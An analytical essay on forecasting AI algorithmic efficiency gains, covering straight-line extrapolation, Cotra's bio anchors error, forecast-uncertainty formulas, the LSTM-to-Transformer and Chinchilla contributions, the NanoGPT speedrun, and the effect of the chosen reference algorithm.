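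Predicting advanced AI from projected compute is an old method. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) traces it to Hans Moravec, Ray Kurzweil and Shane Legg, who compared computers' operations per second with the human brain's. In 1988 Moravec predicted human-level AI by 2010, and in 1999 he moved the date to 2040. Later forecasters added efficiency gains to the calculation, so they had to choose a rate for those gains.

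In *From GPT-4 to AGI*, the first chapter of *Situational Awareness* (2024), Leopold Aschenbrenner assumed that algorithmic efficiency would grow by half an order of magnitude (about 3.2×) a year, a rate he took from Epoch AI's studies of image classifiers and language models. He used the same rate for training compute, so effective compute would grow tenfold a year. Over the nearly five years from GPT-4's release in March 2023 to the end of 2027, that is consistent with his best guess of a 100,000-fold increase, within a range of 1,000× to 1,000,000×. He estimated that the step from GPT-2 to GPT-4 had been about as large, and concluded that models could plausibly do the work of an AI researcher by 2027. He separately counted "unhobbling", his term for changes such as tool use that let a model apply abilities it already has.

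*AI 2027*, published in 2025, only partly projects growth in a straight line. Its *Compute Forecast* projects that the world's stock of AI chips will grow 2.25× a year until the end of 2027. The training compute of the best model in the scenario grows faster, at about 5× a year by Lifland's calculation, partly because training runs get longer. To project efficiency gains, *AI 2027*'s *Takeoff Forecast* takes the pace that human researchers would achieve alone and multiplies it by a factor for the help they get from AI.

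For a revised version of that forecast, Lifland put the recent efficiency gain at 6.3× a year and compute growth at 4.5× a year, so effective compute grows about 28× a year. The evidence he collected pointed to an efficiency gain of about 4× a year, but he increased the logarithmic rate by a third to allow for methods that help more at larger scales. He called this adjustment highly uncertain. Over five years, the adjustment raises the projected efficiency gain from about 1,000× to about 10,000×.

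Epoch AI's interactive model shows how to put a ceiling on a straight line. Its developers started from a gain of 0.4 orders of magnitude a year (2.5×), measured in computer vision, and adjusted it for the difference between that field and the systems they wanted to forecast. They then limited the total with this formula:

A = L × (1 − e^(−v/L))

Here v is the gain that the straight line gives, L is the largest possible gain and A is the gain the model uses. When v is a tenth of L, A is still 95% of v. When v reaches L, A is 63% of L, and after that A barely rises. The developers polled their colleagues to estimate L, and the median in the simulation is about 160,000×. At 0.4 orders of magnitude a year, the line would take about ten years to reach a tenth of that median, so a limit near the median makes little difference to a forecast for the next decade.

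### The case for extending the line

A forecaster can project efficiency gains in a straight line without knowing why efficiency improves or which research directions will succeed. In other technologies, adding a cause to the model has improved forecasts very little. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress* (2017) compared two rules. Under Moore's law, in its general form, a product's cost falls by a constant fraction each year. Under Wright's law, it falls by a constant fraction each time cumulative production doubles, which suggests that manufacturers learn by making things. Wright's law gave only slightly better forecasts, and when one rule missed badly, the other usually missed in the same direction and by a similar amount.

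Expert judgement is the usual alternative to extrapolation, but it can be wrong for a long time. Farmer and Lafond (2015) note in *How predictable is technological progress* that forecasts of the cost of US nuclear power were too low by roughly a factor of three for several decades.

Another argument is that many separate improvements average out. Aschenbrenner writes that individual discoveries seem random while the long-run trend is predictable. This argument depends on most gains being small and independent. Suppose improvements worth 1.2× each arrive at random, about six a year, which gives 3× a year. Over five years, the expected number is 30, with a standard deviation of about 5.5. The total gain would then be about 240×, with a range of about 90× to 650× for one standard deviation either way. If the same average came from breakthroughs worth 10× each, there would be only two or three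 in five years, and one more or fewer would change the total tenfold.

Aschenbrenner also puts the burden of proof on anyone who expects a sudden halt after more than a decade of steady gains. This matters because a slowdown with no predicted date does little to change a short forecast. Suppose there is a 10% chance each year that efficiency gains stop for good. They will certainly stop eventually, but the chance that they last five full years is 0.9⁵, or 59%, so at 3× a year the median five-year forecast is still 243×. The chance that they last falls below half only in the seventh year. Averaging over the possible stopping dates on a logarithmic scale, however, gives about 57×, so someone who extends the line gives the likeliest outcome but leaves out the chance of a large shortfall.

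Forecasts of slow progress have also done badly in AI. Aschenbrenner's example is MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems released in 2021, when the best models solved about 5% of them. The researchers who made the benchmark thought that relying on larger models alone would be impractical and that new algorithms would probably be necessary. Within about a year the best score was 50%, above the top of the range professional forecasters had given. Extra compute helped raise these test scores, so they support a straight-line projection of efficiency gains only indirectly.

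Forecasters can predict when growth will slow if they can see a limit ahead. From 2012, the compute used in the largest training runs doubled every 3.4 months, which is about tenfold growth a year. In 2020, *The Colliding Exponentials of AI* declined to extend that trend because it implied that, without better hardware, a single run would cost between $100 billion and $1 trillion by 2025. Growth of 4× to 5× a year, as in the estimates Lifland collected, multiplies compute by 1,000 to 3,000 in five years, whereas the earlier rate would have multiplied it by 100,000.

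Both Aschenbrenner and Lifland put dates on a slowdown for similar reasons:

- Aschenbrenner expects growth in effective compute to become several times slower after the early 2030s. By then, he argues, spending on training will be close to what the economy can support, chips will already be fully specialised for AI, and most of the available technical talent will be working in the field.
- Lifland has compute growth falling from 4.5× to 1.55× a year between 2028 and 2031. He also has growth in the number of AI researchers, adjusted for quality, falling from 50% to 10% a year from 2028, which would slow efficiency gains.

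The dates for compute are easier to defend than those for efficiency. Anyone can compare the price of a training run with a company's revenue, but it's much less clear how many researchers it takes to keep efficiency improving at a given rate.

Even an accurate projection of effective compute would not be enough to predict what models will be able to do. Erdil (2025), in *What AI can currently do is not the story*, endorses simple extrapolation in many other fields but thinks it leads people to underestimate AI. He reprints a 2016 table in which the AI researcher Andrew Ng listed what AI systems could do. The table has no entry for programming, mathematics or answering questions, so nobody could have used it to extrapolate those abilities. Erdil considers extrapolation more reliable for tasks that AI can already do at a basic level. His criticism applies to trends in abilities, so a forecaster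 could accept it and still project efficiency in a straight line.

### How earlier projections fared

Ajeya Cotra's 2020 biological anchors report contains the best-documented error in an efficiency forecast. Cotra estimated how much compute it would take to train human-level AI, mostly by comparison with the human brain. She then projected how much compute developers could afford and how fast better algorithms would reduce the requirement. Her median date for human-level AI was around 2050.

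Cotra assumed that algorithms would improve by about 30% a year, which halves the required compute about every 2.6 years. Her evidence suggested faster improvement. The AlexNet study gave a halving time of 16 months, and commercial software for a class of optimisation problems had halved its running time every 13 months over 21 years. A survey of six other areas suggested 13 to 36 months. She deliberately lengthened these times, reasoning that researchers can optimise directly for a narrow benchmark, whereas nobody had yet trained a human-level system whose compute they could try to reduce. She wrote that she had spent less time on this part of the model than on any other.

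In *What Happened With Bio Anchors*, Scott Alexander reviewed Cotra's forecast using John Crox's comparison of it with Epoch AI's later figures. Epoch AI put efficiency gains at 3.0× a year and compute growth at 3.6×, so effective compute had grown about 10.7× a year. Cotra's assumptions implied that effective compute would grow 3.6× a year. Over five years, her rate compounds to about 600× and Epoch AI's to about 140,000×. Cotra assumed efficiency gains of 30% a year, which leaves compute growth of about 2.8× a year in her forecast. On a logarithmic scale, roughly three quarters of the error therefore came from efficiency and one quarter from compute.

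When Crox put Epoch AI's figures into a 2023 update of Tom Davidson's model, the predicted date for human-level AI moved from 2043 to 2030. Ho, writing for Epoch AI, says Cotra's original median may have been more than a decade too late. These corrections to the inputs don't show that 2030 is right, and the 3.0× figure is itself one of the disputed estimates.

Extending the measured AlexNet trend would have come closer to 3× a year than Cotra's discounted 30% did, but it would still have fallen far short. Over five years, 30% a year compounds to 3.7×, the AlexNet rate to 13×, and 3× a year to 243×. Alexander argues that the AlexNet rate was low because matching AlexNet had become an easy task with little room left for improvement. If he is right, the choice of reference task caused more error than the decision to extrapolate.

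Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, had criticised the report for using single values for efficiency and similar quantities instead of distributions, which made the model overconfident. Cotra's calculations gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as the median forecast at the time of Alexander's review.

*The Colliding Exponentials of AI* used the AlexNet rate without a discount and projected a gain of about 160× for the decade. At 3× a year, developers would have reached 160× in 4.6 years, around the middle of 2025, and would reach 59,000× in ten years. A commenter on the essay had argued that the AlexNet figures exaggerated progress, since solutions that use less compute are easy to find once someone has solved a problem. Cotra applied a discount partly because of a similar worry. Most later estimates for language models have been higher than the AlexNet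 rate.

That verdict depends on what counts as an efficiency gain. Byrnes estimates that gains from the core learning algorithms alone are about 30% a year, which compounds to 14× over a decade. By that standard, the 2020 projection was more than ten times too high.

### Shrinking improvements in speedrunning and machine learning

Erdil and Sevilla (2023), in *Power-Law Trends in Speedrunning and Machine Learning*, tested a rule in which progress slows. They began with speedrunning, where players try to finish a video game as fast as possible, because it has far longer series of records than machine learning. Across 1,731 records in 25 categories, each new record tended to beat the last by a smaller margin, and the margins shrank roughly as a power of the number of records so far.

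They then tried the same rule on machine learning benchmarks, with data up to November 2021. For 254 benchmarks, they fitted the model to all the record improvements except the last and used it to predict that one. The average error was 10.6%, compared with 16.9% for a forecast of no improvement. In the fitted model, the t-th improvement is proportional to t^(−0.57), so the tenth is about a quarter as large as the first. Improvements are measured in the log-odds of an error, a scale that stretches out scores near 0% and 100%.

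This is some evidence against a constant rate. The time between records was either constant or growing slowly, so smaller improvements meant slower progress on each benchmark. But the records are test scores, which reflect compute as well as methods, and each series follows a single benchmark. Researchers can keep up a field's overall pace by moving to new problems as progress on the old ones slows.

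Long-run progress depends on how the improvements shrink. If they follow a power law with an exponent of −0.57, they still add up without limit, and Erdil and Sevilla saw no sign that the benchmarks were approaching a floor. If each improvement is instead a constant fraction of the one before, the total is finite. A model of this second kind had an average error of 10.8%, so the data can't distinguish between the two. Both models also allow for unusually large improvements. Erdil and Sevilla estimate that about one improvement in 50 is ten times the recent size.

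### How the uncertainty of a projection grows

Farmer and Lafond worked out how far a straight-line forecast is likely to miss, using a model called a random walk with drift. Applied to efficiency, with y_t as its logarithm in year t, the model is

y_t = y_(t−1) + μ + n_t

Here μ is the underlying yearly rate and n_t is a random shock with an average of zero and a variance of σ². The shocks are permanent, so after a lucky year, the next year's growth starts from the higher level of efficiency. In the more familiar method of fitting a line through all the points, a shock affects only one year, and the series then returns to the line.

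To estimate μ, the forecaster averages the last m yearly changes. The intermediate values cancel out, so the estimate is simply the total change over m years divided by m. It differs from the true μ by the average of m past shocks, which has a variance of σ²/m. The forecast for τ years ahead is today's value plus τ times the estimated rate, and its error has two parts:

- **Error in the rate.** The forecast repeats this error every year, so it grows to τ times its original size and has a variance of τ²σ²/m.
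- **Future shocks.** There are τ of them, and their variances add up to τσ².

Past and future shocks are independent, so the total is

forecast variance = σ²(τ + τ²/m)

For a five-year forecast from three years of data, the variance of the forecast error is σ²(5 + 25/3), or 13.3σ². With eleven years of data, it is σ²(5 + 25/11), or 7.3σ². The standard deviations are about 3.7σ and 2.7σ. Even unlimited data would leave a variance of 5σ², because nobody can know the future shocks. The error in the rate adds more variance than those shocks when the forecast reaches further ahead than the data reach back (τ > m).

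These figures assume that the forecaster knows σ. If the forecaster must also estimate σ from the same m changes, the expected squared error, measured in units of the estimated variance, is larger by a factor of (m − 1)/(m − 3). With eleven yearly changes, that adds 25%. With three, the denominator is zero and the expected squared error is infinite, so three yearly changes are too few to put a reliable error bar on the forecast.

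Farmer and Lafond tested the formula on the costs of 53 technologies, including transistors, solar panels and many industrial chemicals. For each past year in the data, they estimated the rate from the previous five yearly changes and forecast costs up to 20 years ahead. This gave them more than 6,000 forecasts to compare with the actual costs. The errors grew with the horizon much as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice the predicted size. Farmer and Lafond attribute this to shocks that tend to persist from one year to the next, which the simple model leaves out. Forecasts improved when they estimated the rate from more years of data, up to the 16 years they tested. Beyond about 11 years ahead, progress tended to be slightly slower than forecast.

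The test gives some support to straight-line projections, with two reservations about applying it to AI. First, Farmer and Lafond started with 66 technologies and dropped 13 that showed no statistically clear improvement, including nuclear power, whose costs rose, so their results describe only technologies that improved over the period as a whole. Second, the fastest-improving technology they kept was DNA sequencing, whose cost fell by a factor of about 2.3 a year, so even an improvement of 3× a year is outside the range of their data.

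Faster technologies were also less predictable. In the data, σ was roughly 0.02 plus 0.76 times the yearly rate, with both measured in natural logarithms. Growth of 3× a year is a rate of 1.10, which suggests a σ of about 0.85. The five-year projection of 243× would then have an 80% range of about 13× to 4,700× with eleven years of data, or about 4× to 13,000× with three. Persistent shocks would widen both ranges.

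The formula also assumes that the past record is exact, but AI's record is disputed. If the true rate is anywhere in Ho's 80% interval, 2× to 50× a year, the five-year gain could be anywhere from 32× to about 310 million×, before allowing for future shocks. A better measurement of the current rate would therefore narrow the forecast far more than a few extra years of equally uncertain data.

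## Checking whether the gains came steadily or in jumps

A straight-line projection is safer if past gains came from many small improvements than if they came from one or two inventions. Ho and colleagues' formula uses the same growth rate for every year, so it can't show which of these happened.

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested whether the gains came steadily or in jumps by running old and new methods side by side. They take Ho and colleagues' estimate to mean that language models became 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. They could account for a 3,360-fold gain, and two changes supplied 88% of that on a logarithmic scale. These figures come from the paper's November 2026 revision, but some essays and forum posts still quote the higher totals from earlier versions.

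### Small gains from individual changes

An ablation experiment removes one component from a working system and measures how much worse the system performs. Gundlach and colleagues built a small Transformer, the type of network behind nearly all current language models, with modern components. It had 3.6 million parameters, about one twenty-thousandth as many as Chinchilla. They swapped one component at a time for its older equivalent, retuned the learning rate (the size of the correction the network makes at each step), and compared how much compute each variant needed to reach a loss of 5.3, the lowest that every variant could reach.

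| Component | Older version | Newer version | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation function (the non-linear step inside each layer) | GeLU | SwiGLU | 1.17× |
| Position encoding (how the network tracks word order) | Sinusoidal | Rotary | 1.44× |
| Placement of normalisation (rescaling that keeps values in a stable range) | After each step | Before each step | 1.87× |
| Type of normalisation | LayerNorm | RMSNorm | 1.09× |
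| Learning-rate schedule | Linear or inverse square-root decay | Cosine decay | Under 1.05× |
| Optimiser (the rule for updating parameters) | SGD | AdamW | 1.67× |

None of these reached 2×. All the tested changes together, including the switch to Transformers from the older LSTM design, came to 7.9× at this scale. Gundlach and colleagues then added rough figures from other papers for changes they had not tested:

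- 2× for mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each token
- 3× for better datasets
- 1.6× for better ways of splitting text into tokens

The total was still only 76×, about 290 times short of 22,000×.

*How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025) describes similar tests by a University of Chicago team on a 165-million-parameter version of GPT-2. Layer normalisation, rotary encoding and FlashAttention, a faster way of running one part of the Transformer, together gave a 3.5× gain. Josephson contrasts this with the 10× to 50× gain that other work attributes to the Transformer itself at large scale. On a logarithmic scale, the Transformer would then account for 65% to 76% of the combined gain. The team did not test each method at several sizes, and based its view of which methods need scale partly on the literature.

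### The move from LSTMs to Transformers

Before 2017, the leading design for language models was the LSTM (long short-term memory network). An LSTM processes text one token at a time and keeps a running summary of fixed size, so information from early in a passage tends to fade. A Transformer lets each token draw directly on any earlier token, and it can process all the tokens in a training passage at once.

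To see whether the Transformer's advantage grows with compute, Gundlach and colleagues trained LSTMs with 1.6 million to 20.5 million parameters and Transformers with 1.6 million to 29 million. All the models were trained on the same web text, with 40 tokens per parameter. They tuned learning rates separately for each design, then fitted the power law for excess loss, L − E = k × C^(−γ), with E set to 1.9.

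The exponent γ was 0.067 for the LSTM and 0.093 for the modern Transformer. A "retro" Transformer, with four components reverted to roughly their 2017 versions, had an exponent of 0.089. Switching from the LSTM to the retro Transformer therefore raised the exponent by about a third, while the refinements since 2017 barely changed it.

The efficiency gain follows from the two fitted curves. Suppose a developer trains the new design with compute C. The old design needs some larger amount, C′, to reach the same loss, so

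k_old × C′^(−γ_old) = k_new × C^(−γ_new)

Solving for C′ and dividing by C gives the gain:

C′/C = (k_old/k_new)^(1/γ_old) × C^(γ_new/γ_old − 1)

If the two exponents are equal, the gain does not depend on compute, C. For the LSTM and the retro Transformer, the exponent on C is 0.089/0.067 − 1, or about 0.33, so each tenfold increase in compute roughly doubles the gain. The Transformer is therefore a scale-dependent innovation, meaning that its efficiency gain grows with the compute used.

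Gundlach and colleagues extended the curves to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, their figure for 2023 training budgets. Under the formula, the total gain from replacing LSTMs with retro Transformers grows about 100-fold, from about 13× at 10¹⁶ FLOP to about 1,300× at the 2023 budget.

### Rebalancing model size and training text

Part of that 1,300× comes from a second change, in how developers divide compute between model size and training data. In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI advised developers with growing budgets to spend most of the extra compute on larger models, with the number of parameters growing as C^0.73 and the number of training tokens only as C^0.27, where C is compute. The Chinchilla study of 2022 found that the two should grow at similar rates. At 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, Kaplan's rule gives a model with about 50 billion parameters and 43 billion training tokens, or less than one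 token per parameter. Chinchilla was trained on 20 tokens per parameter.

Gundlach and colleagues calculated how much compute this mistake wasted without training any models. They assumed the Chinchilla loss formula was correct, used it to predict the loss under Kaplan's rule, and worked out how much compute the best split would need to reach the same loss. At 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, the saving is 3.7×. They had trained their own Transformers with plenty of text per parameter, so they divided the 1,300× by 3.7 and attributed the remaining 352× to the move from LSTMs to Transformers.

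The saving from rebalancing also depends on scale. The same calculation gives a saving of 1.2× at 10²⁰ FLOP and about 14× at 5.9 × 10²³ FLOP, the compute used for Chinchilla. That may explain why the correction took two years. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Byrnes suggests that the mistake mattered little until training runs became very large, and that finding it took many expensive runs.

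The exact factor is uncertain because Gundlach and colleagues used the original Chinchilla constants, which Besiroglu and colleagues later corrected. With the corrected constants, the saving at 1.3 × 10²² FLOP falls from 3.7× to about 2.4×.

The full account for 2012 to 2023 is:

| Source of the gain | Factor at 1.3 × 10²² FLOP | Share of the logarithmic gain |
|---|---|---|
| LSTMs to Transformers | 352× | 72% |
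| Kaplan's rule to Chinchilla's | 3.7× | 16% |
| All other changes | 2.6× | 12% |
| Total | 3,360× | 100% |

The total gain averages 2.1× a year over eleven years, but only 1.09× a year without the first two rows. The total falls short of the 22,000× from Ho and colleagues' work by a factor of 6.5. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that better data, better tokenisers, many small untested changes or an error in the extrapolated slope could explain the gap.

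### How far to trust the extrapolation

The largest of these Transformers took roughly 2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP to train, by the 6ND rule. The 2023 budget is about 65,000 times larger, so the headline result relies on two power laws holding for almost five orders of magnitude beyond the data. Chinchilla had already used 45 times that budget in 2022, so the result also doesn't describe the largest training runs of the time.

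The curves fit the measured points closely, but a small error in slope grows over such a distance. Gundlach and colleagues tested this by changing the gap between the LSTM and Transformer exponents by 25% in either direction. When they held the losses at 10¹⁶ FLOP at their measured values, the total gain ranged from 485× to 35,860×, or 1.8× to 2.6× a year. The upper figure exceeds the 22,000×. The Transformer and the Chinchilla correction still accounted for most of the gain across the range.

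The comparison may also be unfair to LSTMs. Researchers have spent years learning how to scale Transformers, but Gundlach and colleagues found very little published work on scaling LSTMs. Better settings might have given the LSTM a steeper curve. They cite a similar case with optimisers. Researchers long considered SGD much worse than Adam for training Transformers, until a study with very small batches and high momentum (a setting that carries earlier corrections forward) found only a small difference. On the other hand, the training passages were only 128 tokens long, which probably favoured the LSTM because it had little distant text to remember.

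Other studies of how architecture affects scaling have had mixed results. Droppo and Elibol's study of speech, which Gundlach and colleagues cite, also found a steeper curve for Transformers. In machine translation, Bansal and colleagues found little difference between pure Transformers and models that combine Transformer and LSTM parts. A direct test with LSTMs of a billion parameters or more would settle much of the question, though few developers have a reason to pay for one.

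The lack of experiments on data matters more for a forecaster. In one large comparison that Gundlach and colleagues cite, the best dataset gave a tenfold efficiency gain, although most older web datasets were within a factor of three of each other. If better data multiplied the 3,360× gain by 3, the share from the two big changes would fall from 88% to 78%. If it multiplied the gain by 10, their share would fall to 69%.

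Data may have mattered even more than that. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, compared the datasets and model recipes of 2019 with those of 2025. On a reading of their results that they themselves call naive, data accounted for most of the progress between 2019 and 2024.

Some of the smaller gains may be scale-dependent too. Gundlach and colleagues count mixture-of-experts models as a constant 2× gain, but Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) cites two studies in which the gain kept growing with compute. One estimated a gain of 7× at 10²² FLOP and the other 20× at 10²⁰ FLOP. These estimates disagree, but even 7× would raise the total at the 2023 budget to about 12,000×, within a factor of two of Ho and colleagues' figure. It would also make the gains more concentrated, with three changes supplying about 97% of the logarithmic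 total.

Anson Ho writes in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* that much of the measured gain might come from scaling up a handful of such changes. The evidence that gains up to 2023 were concentrated in a few changes is fairly strong, because the result holds even under large changes to the slope, but the evidence for any exact share is weak.

### Why separate gains may not multiply

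Forecasters often build up a rate by multiplying the gains from individual methods. If one method doubles efficiency and another triples it, the combination should give 6×. Gundlach and colleagues tested this assumption by comparing the product of their separate measurements with the result of making all the changes together:

| Comparison | Product of separate gains | Measured together |
|---|---|---|
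| Retro Transformer to modern Transformer | 3.55× | 1.33× |
| LSTM to modern Transformer | 21.7× | 7.9× |

The products are too high by a factor of about 2.7 in both cases, probably because components suit the systems around them. Gundlach and colleagues compare an ablation to putting a Model T engine in a modern car, which might run worse than the original Model T. An old component fits badly among modern ones, so removing a single new component lowers efficiency by more than that component raised it when developers first adopted it. When all the old components are back in place, they fit together again, so the total loss of efficiency is smaller than the product.

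Published claims are another source of upward bias. Gundlach and colleagues found that papers proposing a new method reported significantly larger gains than later papers that included the same method in their comparisons.

The effect on a forecast can be large. On a logarithmic scale, the measured 7.9× is about two thirds of the predicted 21.7×. If the same fraction applied to a list of discoveries whose gains multiplied to 3× a year, the real rate would be about 2.1× a year. Estimates based on whole models, such as Ho and colleagues', don't have this problem because the measured performance already includes any interference between components.

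Gains from different years may also fail to compound because some apply only to the models of their own period. A method of filtering text may help a small model that needs little data, but not a larger one that needs all the text available. Forethought cites a paper that reports that filtering helps at small amounts of compute and hurts at large ones. Similarly, training data aimed at a particular benchmark can save a lot of compute on that benchmark without helping on the tasks that developers care about two years later.

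Suppose efficiency improves by 3× every year, but each year's gain shrinks to √3×, half its size on a log scale, once the next generation of models arrives. After five years, the latest gain and the four reduced ones multiply to 3 × (√3)⁴ = 27×. Compounding the full 3× a year would give 243×. A researcher who compared each generation only with the one before it, on the tasks in use at the time, would still find a 3× gain each year.

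How much this matters depends on which gains expire. The Transformer and the Chinchilla correction have become more valuable as models have grown, and Gundlach and colleagues attribute most of the total gain to them. Expiry is therefore probably a bigger problem for data improvements and small refinements, and for the high rates measured on benchmarks.

### Steps and slopes in other fields

Computer science has a longer record than AI. Sherry and Thompson (2021), in *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?*, used 57 textbooks and more than 1,137 research papers to trace progress on 113 problems, such as sorting a list or finding the shortest route through a network. They counted a new algorithm as an improvement only if it made the number of steps grow more slowly with the size of the problem.

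Over several decades, each problem had an average of only 1.44 improvements after its first algorithm. Nearly half of the problems saw little or no progress, while 14% improved by more than 1,000% a year on average, usually because someone found a way to avoid exponential growth in the number of steps. Algorithms had "large, but infrequent" improvements, whereas computer hardware improved smoothly over the same decades.

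Sherry and Thompson also found that progress depended on problem size. The median yearly improvement was 6% for problems with a thousand data points and 28% for those with a billion. The newest algorithm was the same in both cases, but its advantage was greater on the larger problems, much as the Transformer's advantage grows with compute.

This method exaggerates how uneven progress is, because it leaves out every change that makes an algorithm faster by a constant factor. Doubling the speed of a sorting routine, for example, would not appear in the data. Sherry and Thompson also studied only algorithms that guarantee an exact answer, which neural network training does not. Their results are better evidence that large jumps are common in algorithm design than that small gains are unimportant.

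Other records include both steady gains and jumps. *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026), by the AI evaluation organisation METR, collected seven series of improvements in algorithms and software. One of the steadiest is for Stockfish, a chess program whose developers add many small changes. On fixed hardware, it has gained about 50 points a year since 2013 on the standard chess rating scale, Elo.

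The series for matrix multiplication looks very different. It tracks an exponent that describes how the number of operations grows with the size of the matrices. Researchers lowered the exponent from 2.81 in 1969 to 2.38 in 1990, but six improvements between 2010 and 2024 lowered it by only 0.0024 in total. A forecaster extending the trend from 1969 to 1990 would have expected a far larger drop.

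### The NanoGPT speedrun

The NanoGPT speedrun is the closest thing to a complete public record of algorithmic efficiency gains in language models. Contestants compete to train a model about the size of the smallest GPT-2 (124 million parameters) to a loss of 3.28 as fast as possible on eight Nvidia H100 chips. They publish their code, so each improvement has a date, a size and a description.

Between May 2024 and March 2026, 36 contributors set 77 records, and training time fell from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes. That is a 31-fold speedup, so the average record was only about 4.6% faster than the one before. METR (2026) sorted the records by how original each idea was, with help from an AI model. Records in the two least original groups, "shallow" and "moderate", accounted for about 21× of the speedup, or 89% on a logarithmic scale. Their changes included adjusting settings and installing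 newer software. One contestant gained 30% by adopting a newly released software library.

This is almost the reverse of Gundlach and colleagues' result, in which two large changes supplied 88%. The contest's rules explain much of the difference. Contestants start with a Transformer, so the largest jump in the historical record happened before the contest began. They also work at one small size, where methods that depend on scale are unlikely to help much, and any measurable reduction in time can set a record.

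METR also sorted the records by where the ideas came from. Ideas taken directly from papers or software libraries gave 6.7×, adaptations of existing ideas gave 3.0×, and new inventions gave 1.6×. The first 20 records came mostly from updating an old recipe, so the 31× is a poor guide to the yearly rate of discovery. In *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* (2026), Hans Gundlach treats the contest as a replay of progress since GPT-2 in 2019 and gets about 1.6× a year in training compute, close to the 1.7× in the AlexNet study.

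Most of the gains were small, but they came unevenly. METR's later review of the contest found little improvement between January and August 2025, and regular new records from September on.

It's also unclear how many of the gains would carry over to large models. Muon, an optimiser that first appeared in the speedrun, has since been used to train large Chinese models such as Kimi K2. But Gundlach notes that the speedrun's founder, Keller Jordan, does not expect some of the other tricks to scale, and that gains were slightly larger for small models than for bigger ones.

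### How uneven gains can look smooth

A trend can look steady even if a few large discoveries supply much of the growth. Amodei, in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (2025), gives no frequencies for his compute multipliers of about 1.2×, 2× and 10×, but suppose a company finds three of the small ones a year, a medium one every two years and a large one every five years. If they all multiply, average growth is

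1.2³ × 2^0.5 × 10^0.2 ≈ 3.9× a year

which is close to his guess of 4×. In about four years out of five there is no 10× discovery, and growth averages 2.4×. If discoveries arrive independently at these rates, the large ones contribute a third of the logarithmic growth but about three quarters of its variance. The small and medium ones keep the line rising in ordinary years, while the rare ones largely determine how far it gets.

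Amodei also argues that a release can look like a leap when it is on the trend. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from December 2024, surprised many people because it cost so little to train. He reasons that with gains of 4× a year, a model as good as the American ones of about a year earlier should cost three to four times less. He judged DeepSeek-V3 to be about 2× worse than those models on the scaling curve, so a cost about eight times lower would be normal. The argument depends on his estimate of the trend and on training costs that Anthropic has published only roughly.

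Scale-dependent innovations also smooth the record, because their gains build over many years as compute grows. If training compute grows 4.5× a year, the Transformer's gain over the LSTM grows by 4.5^0.33, or about 1.6× a year, without any new discovery. Comparing each year's models with LSTMs would show this as steady progress, but comparing them with early Transformers would not. A smooth curve is therefore weak evidence that discoveries came steadily. The growth from scale-dependent innovations would also stop if compute stopped growing.

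### A model with occasional jumps

A simple model can show how misleading a short record may be. Suppose small improvements raise efficiency by 1.3× every year, and 10× jumps occur at random, on average once every five years. These numbers are only illustrative, but the frequency of jumps roughly matches recent history. Transformers arrived in 2017 and the Chinchilla correction in 2022, and Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the later shift to reasoning models was equivalent to using about 10× as much pretraining compute.

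The long-run rate is 1.3 × 10^0.2, or about 2.1× a year. A forecaster with three years of data would almost never measure that rate. The expected number of jumps in three years is 0.6, so the chance of seeing none is e^(−0.6), or 55%. The other chances follow from the same distribution, the Poisson:

| Jumps in three years | Share of three-year windows | Measured yearly rate | Straight-line projection for five years |
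|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55% | 1.3× | 3.7× |
| One | 33% | 2.8× | 172× |
| Two | 10% | 6× | about 8,000× |
| Three or more | 2% | 13× or more | 370,000× or more |

The median gain over the next five years is 37× in every row because the jumps are independent of one another. A forecaster who has just seen two jumps would project 8,000×, which has only a 2% chance of coming true. A forecaster who has seen none would project 3.7×, and there is a 63% chance that the actual gain will be at least ten times larger.

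A longer record makes the measured rate more reliable. A ten-year record contains two jumps on average, and the measured rate falls between 1.6× and 2.6× in 72% of cases. Gradual jumps help only modestly. If each 10× gain arrived evenly over five years, as a scale-dependent method's might, only 20% of three-year windows would miss the jumps altogether, but the spread of measured logarithmic rates would shrink by about 30%.

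Jumps also make the error bars from Farmer and Lafond's formula unreliable. In this model the true σ, the typical size of a yearly shock, is ln 10 × √0.2, or about 1.03. That is close to the 0.85 that their data suggest for a technology improving 3× a year. But a forecaster who estimates σ from a three-year window without a jump sees three identical yearly changes and gets zero. More than half of three-year windows have no jump, and in those the formula would put no uncertainty around a rate of 1.3× a year, even though the long-run rate is 2.1×.

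## Choosing the reference point and updating it

The measured rate of efficiency gain depends on the choice of reference algorithm, the older method that newer methods are compared with, and reference benchmark, the test or index used to judge whether methods perform equally well. Changing either one can make progress look faster or slower even when models are improving at the same pace.

### The reference algorithm

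In experiments by Gundlach and colleagues, the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew with compute, so the rate of progress depends on the baseline. They consider a series of mixture-of-experts Transformers that all use the same method, while training compute grows 4.1× a year. Measured against LSTMs, the series becomes about 63% more efficient each year because of growth in compute rather than new inventions. Against dense Transformers, which use the whole network for every token, the yearly gain is 0%, because they treat the mixture-of-experts advantage as a constant 2×.

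Using transformers sized by Kaplan's rule as the reference point gives a third growth rate, which changes with scale. If compute grows 4.1× a year, the savings from the Chinchilla correction grow about 39% a year between 10²⁰ and 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, and about 64% a year from there to Chinchilla's compute budget.

Over five years, the same series of models looks like this:

| Reference algorithm | Efficiency gain | Growth in training compute | Growth in effective compute |
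|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 11.5× | 1,160× | about 13,300× |
| Dense Transformer | 1× | 1,160× | 1,160× |

Both rows correctly describe the same improvement. LSTMs benefit less from scale, so matching each advance takes more compute with an LSTM.

A forecast will be wrong if it measures the target from one reference point and efficiency gains from another. Suppose some ability needs 10,000 times the training compute of today's best model, using today's methods. If compute grows 4.1× a year and methods stay the same, developers will reach that level in 6.5 years. A forecaster who adds the 63% annual gain from the LSTM comparison will calculate that effective compute grows 6.7× a year and predict 4.9 years. That prediction is too early because it measures the target relative to today's Transformers but the efficiency gains relative to LSTMs.

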